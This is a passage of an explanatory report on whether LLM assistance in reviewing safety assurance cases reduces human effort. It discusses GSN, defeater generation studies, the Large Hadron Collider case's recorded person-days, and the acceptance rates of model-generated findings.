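# Does LLM Review Assistance Make Safety Assurance Cases Cheaper or More Expensive to Produce?

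## What is an assurance case, and what does an LLM do when it reviews one?

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has some property its users depend on. When the property is safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), a common reference for writing these arguments, limits the definition to "a defined application in a defined environment". So a case for a train's brakes on one railway line does not automatically hold for the same brakes on a steeper line.

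Companies write assurance cases in aerospace, rail, road vehicles, nuclear power and healthcare, usually to show a regulator that a product meets a certification standard. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) lists ISO 26262 (for road vehicles) and UL 4600 (for autonomous ones) among the standards that promote them, and the US Food and Drug Administration among the regulators. AI developers have begun to work towards safety cases for their own models. OpenAI published initial guidelines for them in September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, and called them an "aspirational north star". According to Yu and colleagues, the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents.

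Every assurance case has claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the brake engages within 100 milliseconds". Evidence is the material that supports a claim, such as test results, design specifications or simulations. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence should convince someone of the claim. Authors normally start with one broad claim and split it into narrower ones until a piece of evidence can support each one directly.

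Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the most widely used notation for assurance cases, turns this hierarchy into a diagram. A rectangle, or "goal", holds a claim. A parallelogram, or "strategy", describes the step from a claim to the smaller claims beneath it, and a circle, or "solution", points to an item of evidence. Other shapes record context, assumptions and justifications. One strategy in the standard is to argue that a system is safe because its designers have eliminated all hazards, which assumes that they have identified all credible hazards. That assumption is an obvious one to challenge, and the diagram makes it easy to see, though stating it doesn't make it true.

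### One claim from the Large Hadron Collider

Most assurance cases contain proprietary information, so few are public. Viger, Joyce and colleagues built a public one for the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN (*Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, 2026). The collider's beams travel around 27-kilometre rings with enough energy to wreck the machine. If a beam becomes unstable, the protection system must steer it out of the ring and into a large graphite block within 400 microseconds of the failure, an operation called a beam dump. The machine's subsystems send a signal called the beam permit when conditions are fine. A component called the beam interlock collects these permits and passes the result to the dumping system.

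One claim in the case is that the interlock will transmit the loss of the permit to the dumping system in less than 100 microseconds. An author using plain GSN would write this as a goal and look for evidence to support it. Viger and colleagues used eliminative argumentation, an extension of GSN in which the author writes down reasons to doubt the claim, called defeaters. The author then either shows how the design deals with each defeater or leaves it in the case as a residual risk.

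The team listed four defeaters for this claim, which are ways the message could be blocked or delayed. One is that damage to the permit loop, the line that carries the signal, could interfere with the transmission. The loop is designed so that such damage stops the machine. It carries a 10 MHz signal while all is well, and if damage makes the signal disappear, the dumping system treats its absence as a request to dump the beam. There are also redundant loops. The whole case has 506 nodes, of which 105 are defeaters, and the team recorded 91.9 working days on it.

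The article also contains a small discrepancy of the kind reviewers look for. The claim allows the interlock less than 100 microseconds, but the article's hardware description gives 20 to 120 microseconds for the interlock to receive, process and redirect a permit signal. The two figures may measure different spans, or one may need correcting. The total appears to stay within the overall limit either way, since 80 microseconds to detect the beam loss, 120 for the interlock and 178 for the slowest dump add up to 378. Any careful reader can spot the mismatch in a few minutes, but resolving it takes someone who knows where each measurement begins and ends, and may well require asking CERN.

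### How people review a case

The developer normally reviews an assurance case while preparing it, and then an independent assessor or a regulator reviews it and decides whether to accept it. The working group recommends that the developer's reviewers either keep some independence from the authors or consider what a regulator would find unconvincing. Early review is worthwhile because a flawed argument is easier to replace before a project has collected all its evidence.

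The GSN standard sets out a review procedure that Tim Kelly of the University of York published in 2007. It has four steps:

1. *Understand the argument.* The reviewer identifies the main claims, strategies, assumptions and evidence. In a badly organised case this takes what the standard calls "industrial archaeology", and whole rounds of comments can go on presentation alone.
2. *Check its form.* The reviewer looks for circular reasoning, claims with nothing beneath them and evidence with no clear role. Software can do part of this.
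3. *Check that it says enough.* The standard gives the example of a factory press whose authors argue that it is safe because a cage surrounds the motor and drive belts. The missing step is the hazard, an operator's hands getting trapped in the machinery.
4. *Try to defeat it.* The reviewer asks whether the premises, even if true, are strong enough to carry the conclusion.

Each step depends on the one before and demands more expertise. Defeating an argument is hard because assurance arguments are generally inductive, meaning their premises make the conclusion probable without guaranteeing it. A reviewer can rebut such an argument with evidence that a claim is false, such as an old incident report describing a failure that has supposedly never occurred. Or the reviewer can undercut it by accepting the premise but showing that it doesn't support the conclusion. In the standard's example, a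 driver doing 80 miles per hour seems to be breaking the speed limit, but the road turns out to be private. Some undercutting argument is always possible in theory, so reviewers also need to judge when to stop.

The standard adds an audit of the evidence to these steps. For example, if the case depends on a claim that the hazard log shows every hazard closed, somebody has to check the log to confirm it.

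For cost, the important distinction is between review work that requires only the document and work that requires knowledge of the system. A careful outsider can find a circular argument, but according to the working group, recognizing that the authors left out an inconvenient fact takes extensive knowledge of the domain. Reviewers usually know less about the system than the authors do, and an LLM given only the text of the case is at the same disadvantage.

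### Three forms of LLM assistance

LLM review assistance means using a large language model to criticise an assurance case. Researchers have tried three forms of it, and each does a different part of the work that people would otherwise do.

The most studied form of LLM review is proposing defeaters, which corresponds to Kelly's last step. In an early experiment, *CoDefeater* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) told GPT-3.5 to act as a safety analyst, gave it one claim at a time and asked for every distinct defeater it could find. The model had no documentation of the system. One claim, from the case for a small drone, was that the battery holds enough charge for the mission. A human analyst had already written the defeater "Unless the battery monitor is not calibrated/inaccurate." The model added others, including outside interference, such as bird attacks, that the drone would have to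 dodge repeatedly. Birds do attack drones, but the model also proposed far-fetched defeaters, including some about budget constraints.

GPT-3.5 also overlooked a problem when the researchers ran the same test on the collider case. Human analysts had questioned whether 10 MHz was the right signal to monitor, since a similar high-frequency signal might be mistaken for a valid permit, but GPT-3.5 accepted the assumption. This is an example of a missed flaw, a real weakness that a review fails to report. Missed flaws affect cost because people still have to look for them. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the example doesn't show how often current models make this mistake.

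In this form of assistance, the model lists candidate defeaters. Engineers then triage them, checking each one against the case and the system and deciding whether to keep it. In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, a talk to safety practitioners, Viger (2025) argued that this arrangement limits the danger of hallucination. Because engineers treat a defeater as a question to consider, an invented one creates false doubt and leads at worst to excessive caution, whereas a model that wrongly declared a system safe would create false confidence. This safety argument is persuasive, at least where engineers keep looking for defeaters themselves, as Viger recommends, but dismissing each false doubt takes time and so adds to the cost of the case. Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian safety consultancy, has already built defeater generation into Socrates, its commercial tool for editing assurance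 cases.

An LLM can also check the case against written criteria. Yu and colleagues expressed established review criteria as formal rules, each linked to the problems it can reveal and to possible remedies. They turned the rules into prompts and had four models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, review cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. A fixed list of criteria makes the review more systematic than an open-ended request for doubts, and much of the list is routine checking that tires human readers. Some of the models' comments were still hallucinated or too generic to help a developer, and Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers must refine the results.

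The remaining form tries to sort good findings from bad after a model has produced them. Findings are the individual criticisms that engineers must judge. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, worked with 171 defeaters that an LLM had generated for the collider and for a car's adaptive cruise control. Each defeater should have three parts: *what* the flaw is, *where* in the case it lies and *why* it matters. Human reviewers had scored each part 0 if it was absent or did not comply with the format, 1 if it was generic and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. The researchers then trained a program to predict those scores. The program uses BERT, a small language model from 2018, to convert text into lists of numbers and so measure how close a defeater's wording is to the part of the case it challenges. Conventional classifiers then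 predict the scores.

A score of this kind measures how well a finding is stated, not whether it is right. One defeater in the data concerns the collider's total reliance on its beam loss monitors. It received full marks for *what* and *where*, and a 1 for *why*. Yet the article by Viger and colleagues describes those monitors as an additional layer of protection. The interlock has about 200 connections to other systems, and any connected system that enters an unsafe state can trigger a dump before the monitors detect a problem. An engineer would have to weigh the doubt against that fact, which a score for wording does not take into account. Sorting may leave engineers with fewer defeaters to read, but they still have to judge the ones that remain.

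All three forms differ from drafting, where the model writes claims, builds the argument or selects the evidence. In an example from Viger's talk, an engineer asks whether a vehicle's automated braking is safe at night, and the model replies that it is, thanks to infrared sensors that the vehicle doesn't have. An error like this enters the case as support for a claim, whereas a mistaken review finding stays outside the case until an engineer accepts it. Drafting also replaces writing that somebody would otherwise have done, but review assistance adds a task unless people then read less, search less or repeat fewer rounds of comments. The two overlap when a reviewing model also suggests a remedy, as in the method of Yu and colleagues.

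### What "cheaper" has to mean

The question is whether LLM review assistance lowers the net human effort needed to produce an assurance case of the same quality. That depends on whether the displaced work (the effort people no longer spend because the model did the task) exceeds the time they spend preparing material for the model, triaging its findings and acting on them.

The time spent acting on findings has to be counted carefully. If a finding exposes a flaw that human reviewers would have caught anyway, the repair takes about as much work with or without the model. If the finding is wrong, the time spent on it is wasted. A real flaw that nobody else would have noticed is harder to count, because repairing it adds work but also improves the assurance case.

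Suppose, using invented figures, that a human review takes ten person-days, where a person-day is eight hours of one person's work. With a model's help, the human reading falls to seven days and triage takes two, but the team spends three more repairing flaws that it would otherwise have missed. The total is twelve days, so the project manager sees a cost increase of a fifth. However, reaching the old level of quality took only nine days, and the other three went into improving the case. Now suppose that a second team trusts the model more, cuts its own reading to four days, spends two on triage and overlooks a serious flaw that the old review would have found. This review costs less because it takes only six days, but it leaves the case worse than the old review would have.

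Timesheets alone are not enough to distinguish these outcomes, so a fair comparison must also measure quality. That is difficult because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real assurance case. Counting defeaters is a poor substitute because a model can easily add more, and a longer list may only mean more to read.

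## What does an assurance case cost without an LLM, and how has that been measured?

The most detailed public figure is the 91.9 person-days that Viger and colleagues recorded for the Large Hadron Collider assurance case. Few other teams have published their working time. Published figures are more often consultancy fees, calendar months or page counts, which nobody can convert into hours without guessing.

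### The Large Hadron Collider study

Four people built the case: three engineers from Critical Systems Labs and a doctoral student who had researched assurance cases for four years. They spent two weeks collecting and studying public documents about the machine protection system, then about seven weeks writing the argument, with each person in charge of one subsystem. Five more engineers reviewed the result over another two weeks, and then three senior CERN experts checked it. The team made 2,543 edits (additions, changes and deletions) to reach the final 506 nodes.

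The published timesheet covers four engineers. Two junior engineers each recorded 28.0 days creating the case, and a senior engineer recorded 31.4 days on the same work. A second senior engineer, working part time, recorded 4.5 days for review, verification and validation.

These figures work out to about 5.5 nodes per person-day and five edits per surviving node. Adding the 506 surviving nodes accounts for only a fifth of the edits, so the team did a lot of reworking. The article doesn't report how many of the other 2,000 or so edits were responses to review comments.

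Viger and colleagues call the effort negligible beside the ten years it took to build the collider, which is an odd comparison because the 91.9 person-days are labour and the ten years are calendar time. Their comparison in money is sounder. They put the cost of the protection system at roughly $200 million. At an assumed $1,500 per person-day, the assurance case would cost about $138,000, less than 0.1% of that. Still, a safety team deciding whether to use an LLM will compare the 91.9 person-days with its own budget.

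It is hard to tell whether 91.9 days is high or low for a case of this size. The total includes time spent learning how the protection system works, which the system's own engineers would not have needed. But Critical Systems Labs had audited parts of the same system for CERN between 2009 and 2012, and Viger and colleagues acknowledge that this helped. *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large*, an earlier account of the project by Millet, Diemert and colleagues, describes the four engineers as having no prior knowledge of the system, but also mentions that some of the company's authors already knew it from those audits.

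A bigger omission is the work of producing evidence, since the 91.9 days cover only building an argument from evidence that already existed. The team wrote its case years after CERN had designed, built and documented the protection system, and most of the evidence nodes cite public documents. Where the documents offered no support, the team left the doubt in the case as a residual risk. On an ordinary project, the team writes the case while the system is still in development, and somebody has to produce the test results and analyses. *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (2015), a case study of an IT service, reports that the staff learned to read GSN in a lecture of about an hour, but that collecting evidence was the hardest part of the work because they had prepared none, even for things they claimed.

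### How much of the effort was review?

The timesheet lists 4.5 of the 91.9 days as review, or about 5%. That is almost certainly too low, because the people who booked their time as creation also reviewed each other's work. During the seven weeks of writing, the developers met twice a week for two hours to go through the argument. If all four attended every session, the 14 sessions took eight person-hours each, or 14 person-days in total. Adding the 4.5 booked days brings review to 18.5 days, about 20% of the total.

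The 20% figure also has problems. Attending every session would have taken 3.5 of the part-time engineer's 4.5 days, so the sum probably counts that person's attendance twice. Without the double counting, review comes to 15 days, or 16%. The article also says the sessions were twice weekly in its description of the method, but weekly in its lessons learned. Not all of the session time was review, because the developers also added links between parts of the argument.

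The timesheet has no row for the five additional reviewers. Millet and colleagues attribute about 92 days to four safety engineers, so the five reviewers' time appears to fall outside the total. Neither publication gives their hours. The table shows how much the review share depends on assumptions about these reviewers and the sessions.

| What counts as review | Review (person-days) | Total (person-days) | Review share |
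|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Booked review time only | 4.5 | 91.9 | 5% |
| Booked time and weekly sessions, four people | 11.5 | 91.9 | 13% |
| Booked time and twice-weekly sessions, without double counting | 15.0 | 91.9 | 16% |
| Booked time and twice-weekly sessions, four people | 18.5 | 91.9 | 20% |
| As in the row above, plus one day from each of the five reviewers | 23.5 | 96.9 | 24% |
| As above, but with ten days from each of the five reviewers | 68.5 | 141.9 | 48% |

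The last row assumes that five engineers did nothing else for two weeks, which seems unlikely. A share of between 15% and 30% of their time is more plausible. Even this estimate excludes the time of the three CERN experts, who made 20 comments on the argument and caused the team to reclassify 27 of the 105 defeaters. No one reported how long this took them.

The share matters because review assistance can replace only work that people were doing as review. A model that replaced all of that work could save at most 4.5 days of one person's time if the lower figure is right, or 18.5 days (nearly four working weeks) if the higher one is. Any break-even calculation is therefore uncertain too.

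Some of the session time would also be hard for an LLM to replace. The developers used the sessions to find places where one branch of the argument depended on another, and recorded six such dependencies. For example, the claim that the beam dumping system can safely absorb a beam holds only if the beam has its normal particle density, which the dumping system doesn't control. They resolved this doubt by linking to the part of the case about the beam loss monitors. An LLM that reads all four branches might find such a link too, but knowledge of the subsystems was spread across the team, and some of what the engineers told each other was probably not written in the case.

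### How good were the human defeaters?

Viger and colleagues also measured the precision and recall of the team's work. Precision is the share of reported defeaters that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant defeaters that the team reported. The CERN experts confirmed all 102 defeaters that the team had classified as relevant, which gives a precision of 1.0.

They also identified six that the team had missed, so recall was 102 out of 108, or 0.94. The team had written down two of the six but dismissed them as irrelevant. Three were in the case as ordinary claims, which CERN turned into defeaters. The sixth was new, a doubt about whether the monitoring system processes the beam energy correctly.

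This precision is not directly comparable with the acceptance rate for an LLM's findings on the same case. The human defeaters had been through seven weeks of editing, the joint sessions and an internal review before CERN judged them. The authors then sorted them again, marked three of the 105 as not relevant and excluded those three from the precision calculation. A model's raw list has had no such filtering. A fair comparison would require a record of every doubt the engineers raised, including those they later deleted.

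The final sorting made little difference by itself. CERN judged only one of the 105 defeaters irrelevant, so precision would have been 99% without the sorting. Most of the filtering must have happened earlier, during drafting, when nobody counted the rejected ideas or the time spent on them. That time is the human equivalent of triage, and it is included in the days recorded as creation.

The recall figure is probably too high as well, because a defeater counts as missed only if the CERN experts noticed it while reading the team's argument. A flaw that both groups overlooked doesn't lower it. Viger and colleagues expect lower precision and recall on systems less mature than the collider.

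CERN's experts already knew about 94 of the 104 relevant defeaters, according to the article's categories (it prints 95, but the categories add up to 94). The other ten were doubts that the public documents did not resolve. Millet and colleagues had described ten defeaters as exposing unmitigated risks, while the later article says more cautiously that the documents did not detail them. Dividing the 91.9 days by ten gives about nine person-days per doubt of this kind. This figure is crude because the team also produced a complete argument that CERN can use for other purposes, but it does connect effort with results.

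### Fees, months, pages and nodes

Official inquiries sometimes publish costs that companies would otherwise keep private. One such inquiry followed the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 when leaking fuel met an exposed hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). The report of the inquiry, which Haddon-Cave led, found that the aircraft's safety case took nearly four years to produce, cost more than £400,000 and "missed the key dangers" (quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*). Consultancy fees for a second Nimrod safety case exceeded £3 million, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

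At an assumed rate of £800 a day, £400,000 would pay for 500 person-days, more than five times the effort recorded for the collider. But fees include the consultants' overheads and profit, and exclude the time of the customer's own staff, who have to supply documents, answer questions and read drafts. Neither sum alone is enough to work out how much of the work was review. The Nimrod case also shows that a high price is weak evidence of quality.

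Elapsed time is a worse guide to effort. The collider case took about 11 weeks from the first reading to the end of the internal review. Four people working full time for that long would have put in 220 person-days, more than double what the team booked. The gap could be far larger for a case that takes four years, because the authors may spend months waiting for design decisions or test results. A model that responds in minutes could shorten some of these waits without reducing anyone's workload, and a manager who looked only at delivery dates would record that as a saving.

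Page count is easy to obtain but is a poor measure of the effort behind an assurance case. A 500-page case may consist largely of copied specifications, and its length doesn't show how carefully anyone read them. Length is an even poorer measure now that a model can write pages with almost no human effort.

Node counts are an imprecise measure of output, partly because sources count the same case differently. The collider case has 506 nodes in the 2026 article and 509 in the account by Millet and colleagues. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, list only 330 because they count just claims, evidence, defeaters and residual risks. Depending on the count, the same team produced either 5.5 nodes a day or 3.6. A node can also be anything from a one-line note to a claim that takes a week to support.

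Hours per line of code would suit a product that is mostly software. It would make little sense for the collider, since much of the argument is about magnets, monitors and a block of graphite. Even in software, a short piece of code that triggers an emergency stop may need far more argument than thousands of lines that draw a display. Public figures for the hours of work in a nuclear safety case are hard to find, even though the practice of writing safety cases began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s.

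### What surveys and estimates add

Engineers have to revisit an assurance case whenever the system changes, so producing the first version is only part of the work. Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk (2016), in *Practitioners’ Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software*, studied this work at a company that makes industrial control systems. Before developers there commit a code change, they report which functions, documents and tests it affects, and these reports become a crucial part of the safety case. Borg and colleagues interviewed 14 engineers in Sweden and India and estimated that an engineer spends 50 to 100 hours a year on such analyses, or roughly 6 to 12 person-days.

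The estimate is rough. One engineer said an average analysis takes five minutes, while three said one to two days. One senior engineer thought a typical developer does 20 analyses a year for bug fixes, and another thought a normal analysis takes about four hours, which gives 80 hours a year. But the engineers overall estimated one analysis a week, which at four hours each would be about 200 hours a year.

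At the lower end, if 100 engineers each spent 50 hours a year on these reports, the company would use 625 person-days annually, nearly seven times what the collider team recorded for its entire case. The company has hundreds of engineers, though not all of them necessarily write reports. But not all of this time is added by the safety case. One senior developer told the researchers that the exploratory work "would require almost as much time without the formal" analysis, since a developer has to understand a problem before fixing it. Estimates of how much work an LLM would replace face the same difficulty, because removing the form engineers fill in afterwards saves very little time if they would have studied the system anyway.

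Larger surveys have mostly measured things other than cost. In *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice*, de la Vara, Borg and colleagues obtained 97 valid responses, but they asked how often particular situations and difficulties arise, not how many hours they take. In *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) had nine practitioners rate the challenges of using assurance cases by importance. Navigating large cases came first, followed by managing change. These ratings suggest where the labour goes but don't measure how much there is.

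*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) is the survey closest to the question of review. All 19 practitioners interviewed had used review to gain confidence in a case, and 12 had used defeaters. Thirteen named additional work as a barrier to using such methods, and one warned that checking every step of an argument is labour-intensive. Another described a company that had written a safety case for each release of its product and then looked systematically for doubts about it. The company found about 25 problems it had not seen before, around 12 of which were not easy to fix. No one reported how many hours the search or the repairs took, although the repairs may well have taken longer.

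In the absence of measurements, Diemert and Weber built a mathematical model of one related task, quantitative confidence assessment. Engineers state how strongly they believe each piece of evidence, and a formula combines their answers into a degree of belief in the main claim. For a case of about 350 nodes, the model predicts that this takes 13 to 26 hours, depending on the method, on top of the usual work of preparing a case.

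Most of that prediction follows from the assumption that each judgement about evidence takes five minutes on average. The example has 132 pieces of evidence, so these judgements account for 11 of the 13 hours in the quickest method. At ten minutes each, the total would be 24 hours. Diemert and Weber point out that some checks take seconds, such as confirming that someone approved a document, while others need a long review or consultation. Their model is useful for comparing methods, but it can't serve as a baseline for measuring savings until somebody times the judgements.

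### Does the effort make systems safer?

All these figures measure what goes into an assurance case, and much less is known about the benefits. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found very little research on whether safety cases are worth their cost. The main study of their effectiveness relied on existing literature and interviews with practitioners. *Safety Cases* describes reports from large projects that had used safety cases successfully as little more than detailed anecdotes. Safety cases also have credible alternatives, such as detailed standards that tell engineers exactly what to do, and money spent on a safety case is likely to come out of some other safety activity.

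Habli and colleagues attribute the lack of evidence partly to how hard the question is to study, and they do not conclude that safety cases are useless. A controlled comparison would require a company to do its safety work twice, which senior managers are unlikely to approve, and accidents are so rare that researchers would have to wait years for results. The collider study was meant to narrow this gap in the evidence, and it showed that building a safety case can reveal relevant doubts. But it did not compare the safety case with other methods of safety analysis, so it can't show whether spending the same 91.9 days on another method would have found more.

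A model saves money only if the safety case still does as much good, and no one has established how that depends on the effort put into the case. If a model takes ten days out of a review, the engineers may have spent those days on routine checks that the model does equally well. They may also have spent them coming to understand the system, and a timesheet would not show the loss of that understanding. Habli and colleagues suggest that manual work, which researchers often treat as a weakness of safety cases, may be part of how the cases do any good.

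Some practitioners' experience fits that idea. A safety specialist told Cheng and colleagues that writing an argument down makes people notice assumptions they have no evidence for. Millet and colleagues tracked how quickly new defeaters appeared in the collider case, and used this to judge when the developers understood the system well enough to ask CERN probing questions. Both are reasons to take the idea seriously, though neither measures safety.

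The value of an hour's work may also vary between systems. One hypothesis that Habli and colleagues consider worth testing is that a more rigorous argument would achieve very little for the wheel brakes of a conventional piloted aircraft, but would reduce accidents and other safety events for an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. If so, cutting the same number of hours from both assurance cases could be safe for the wheel brakes but harmful for the unmanned aircraft.

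The missing evidence counts against using a model, but if nobody has shown that the present amount of human review is worthwhile, there is also no strong reason to keep every hour of it. Trials can still answer the narrower question of whether engineers with a model find the same known flaws in less time than engineers without one.

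## How much of what an LLM reviewer reports is usable?

Engineers who judged an LLM's findings accepted between a quarter and a third of them, though both figures come from one research project. Most other studies have measured something easier, such as how closely a model's findings resemble a list people had already written, or how clearly the findings are worded. Neither measure shows whether an engineer would act on a finding, and a clear but irrelevant finding takes about as long to read as a good one.

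### Early tests against human answers

*Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* initially suggested that generative AI could help engineers find defeaters, since eliminative argumentation doesn't guarantee that they will think of every relevant one. Researchers had no complete list of a real case's flaws, so they mostly tested models by comparing their output with defeaters that human authors had already written.

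In CoDefeater, the GPT-3.5 experiment on the drone and the collider, human assessors compared the model's defeaters with the known ones and recorded a complete match, a partial match or no match. In their NASA review of this literature, *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) count 58 collider claims in the test and quote CoDefeater's finding that the model "completely identified more than half of all defeaters". The model also proposed some feasible defeaters that were not among the known ones.

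That result was encouraging for a model of that generation, but it measures only recall, and precision matters at least as much for cost. The prompt was to list every distinct defeater the model could find. A model can match half of an answer key by producing a very long list, and an engineer would have to read all of it.

A group at York University in Toronto ran two studies of GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023. The earlier study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues, 2023), tested the model with 22 questions about eliminative argumentation. Some covered the rules of the notation, and others required the model to make up an example, such as a claim with a defeater for it. Two researchers rated each answer from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect). The average was 1.40, which the group compared to a grade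 of A.

The quiz shows that GPT-4 Turbo could answer questions about the notation. Graydon and Lehman object to such quizzes because the answers are in manuals that anyone can find online. Making up a defeater is also much easier than finding one, because the model can choose a claim with an obvious weakness. The York group's next study uses a teaching example of this kind, in which the claim is that a light turns on and the defeater is "Unless the bulb is defective".

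*Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*, by Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues, tested the harder task. It used nine fragments of published assurance cases, eight from the collider and one from an air traffic control system, with 20 human-written defeaters in all. The researchers removed these defeaters and asked the model to supply its own, varying whether the prompt included the light bulb example and whether it included background information about the system. Two assessors then rated the model's defeaters from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable).

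| Average rating (lower is better) | No system information | With system information |
|---|---:|---:|
| No example in the prompt | 4.72 | 4.00 |
| One example in the prompt | 2.94 | 3.89 |

Even the best of these results is only "moderately reasonable" on the group's scale. A trivial example about a light bulb helped a great deal when the prompt had no system information. System information helped when there was no example but made the results worse when there was one. Nine fragments are too few to explain this pattern, which may be noise. Preparing background material adds to the cost of LLM review, and this study does not establish that the effort will improve the findings.

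The researchers also used software to measure how similar the model's defeaters were to the human ones. Two of the three measures hardly distinguished the worst condition in the table, whose defeaters people found unreasonable, from the best, whose defeaters they found moderately reasonable. Similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.63 for the worst condition and 0.64 for the best, and a fuzzy comparison of the text gave 0.57 and 0.56. The third measure, which counts overlapping words and phrases, did separate them, at 0.30 and 0.46.

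The answer key also has weaknesses. One of the nine fragments is the 100-microsecond claim about the beam interlock. One of its four human defeaters is that the transmission may be too slow, "i.e. not less than 100 microseconds", which only denies the claim. This may be a reasonable heading for more specific doubts in the full case, but reproducing it would count as a perfect match while giving an engineer no information. In another fragment, two entries in the key are worded identically. A sound doubt that the human authors missed would score badly for similarity.

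### What engineers accepted

The best evidence about usable findings comes from the work on AI-supported eliminative argumentation that Viger presented to safety practitioners. The researchers asked engineers about the model's output in two ways, rather than comparing it with an answer key. The two sets of results are easy to confuse because the percentages are similar.

One study assessed finished cases. In the 2024 conference paper behind the talk, Viger and six co-authors used an LLM to generate the 171 defeaters already mentioned, for the collider case and the 317-node case for a car's adaptive cruise control. The model was from OpenAI's GPT series, according to Yu and colleagues. Developers of each case confirmed 25% of the defeaters, about 43, as reasonable doubts or errors in the argument.

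The researchers also scored how informative each defeater was on its *what*, *where* and *why*. Viger gives two contrasting examples for the cruise control. The first is that an unconsidered factor somewhere in the case might undermine one of its claims, which is true of nearly every assurance case and gives the engineer nothing to check. The second is that the case doesn't consider incorrect inputs from sensors, so the test objectives may be incomplete. This defeater also identifies the affected claim, so an engineer can look it up and see whether the test plan covers faulty sensor data.

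About 52% of the 171 defeaters were concrete in all three parts (*what*, *where* and *why*), and only about 5% were hallucinations beyond repair, meaning irrelevant or incoherent throughout. Many of the others had one weak part. One defeater questions whether the cruise control's radar and machine learning system can keep a safe distance when nobody has analysed its inner workings. Rohlinger and colleagues report that it received full marks for *why*, since unknown workings can hide unknown failures, but only 1 for *what* and 0 for *where*, because it did not identify a specific claim. Two reviewers each gave full marks for *why* to about 70% of the defeaters, but they often disagreed about which ones.

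If 52% of the defeaters were concrete and developers confirmed 25%, then at least 27%, or about 46 findings, were concrete but unconfirmed. The number is higher if some of the confirmed defeaters were vague. These findings specified a flaw, a place and a reason, but did not persuade the people who had built the case. Viger makes the same point about the scoring method, calling informativeness "necessary but not sufficient".

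Hallucination, the problem people most often raise about LLMs, accounts for very few of the unconfirmed findings. Developers left about 128 of the 171 defeaters unconfirmed, but only about nine of the 171 were beyond repair, so roughly 120 made some sense and were still not confirmed. These findings aren't necessarily false. The case may already address the doubt in another branch, or the developers may have ruled out the scenario for reasons they didn't write down. Rejecting a plausible finding can take longer than discarding an incoherent one, because a developer may have to trace the argument through several nodes or ask a colleague.

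In the other test, a user study, eight practitioners used the tool to help develop assurance cases. They added about 32% of the model's defeaters to their cases. They described the defeaters as clear, concise and easy to review, and found the tool especially useful as a check after their own first pass. "Easy to review" was their impression, and the results in Viger's talk do not include working times.

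The 25% and 32% figures should not be averaged, and the difference between them does not show progress, because adding a finding to a case is a different decision from confirming that it describes a reasonable doubt. A practitioner can add a doubt as an open question before knowing whether it is right, and may do so out of caution. The developers who were asked to confirm findings were reviewing arguments they had already completed. The collider case alone contained 105 human defeaters, so the model had to find something that several engineers had missed or treated too lightly.

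The acceptance rate therefore depends on the condition of the case as well as the model's ability. If a model reports 100 separate flaws in a case that has only ten left, the acceptance rate can't exceed 10%, even if the model finds all ten. On a rough draft with 60 flaws, the same model could reach 60%. When a team runs the tool repeatedly on the same case, the rate is likely to fall as they fix what it finds, even if the model hasn't become worse.

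An acceptance rate also gives every accepted finding the same weight. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) draws on 46 publications to list 16 things engineers should record about a defeater, including its severity, its likelihood and the reason for pursuing or dismissing it. The *what*, *where* and *why* scores leave out severity. A list with a 25% acceptance rate could consist of 43 small wording corrections, or it could include a doubt serious enough to delay the product.

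### What the model and the people each missed

In the user study, only the model found about 30% of the defeaters, and only people found about 23%. If both percentages refer to one combined list, the model and people both found the remaining 47%, so people working alone would have found 70% of the list and the model alone 77%.

Those numbers support using the model in addition to human work, since it contributed another 30 defeaters for every 70 that the practitioners found. They give less support for using it as a replacement, because a team that stopped looking for defeaters itself would lose 23% of the list. The overlap could save labour, since the model found those defeaters without human help. But the practitioners recommended making their own first pass and then consulting the model. Teams that do this have already spent the time on the overlap, so they get a better case but do slightly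 more work.

None of these percentages covers flaws that both the model and the people missed. *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, a talk by a safety researcher at City St George's in London (Bloomfield, 2025), describes an attempt to estimate how many defeaters remain unfound. Bloomfield gave ChatGPT and Gemini Pro the report of Hardens, a project on rigorous engineering for nuclear safety, and had them extract its claims and then look for defeaters. He sorted the results by whether the defeaters were identical, one was a more specific version of the other, or they were different.

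ChatGPT's and Gemini's lists shared many general risks, such as unsound tools, incomplete requirements, human error, and missing or incorrect links between the project's documents. ChatGPT's list also included the risk that too much abstraction in a model of the system could conceal real defects. Gemini's list included the same problem in a particular model, written in a language called Cryptol, which according to Gemini left out timing and hardware failures. Only Gemini's list included doubts about the logic of the assurance case itself, and only ChatGPT's included the lack of version control.

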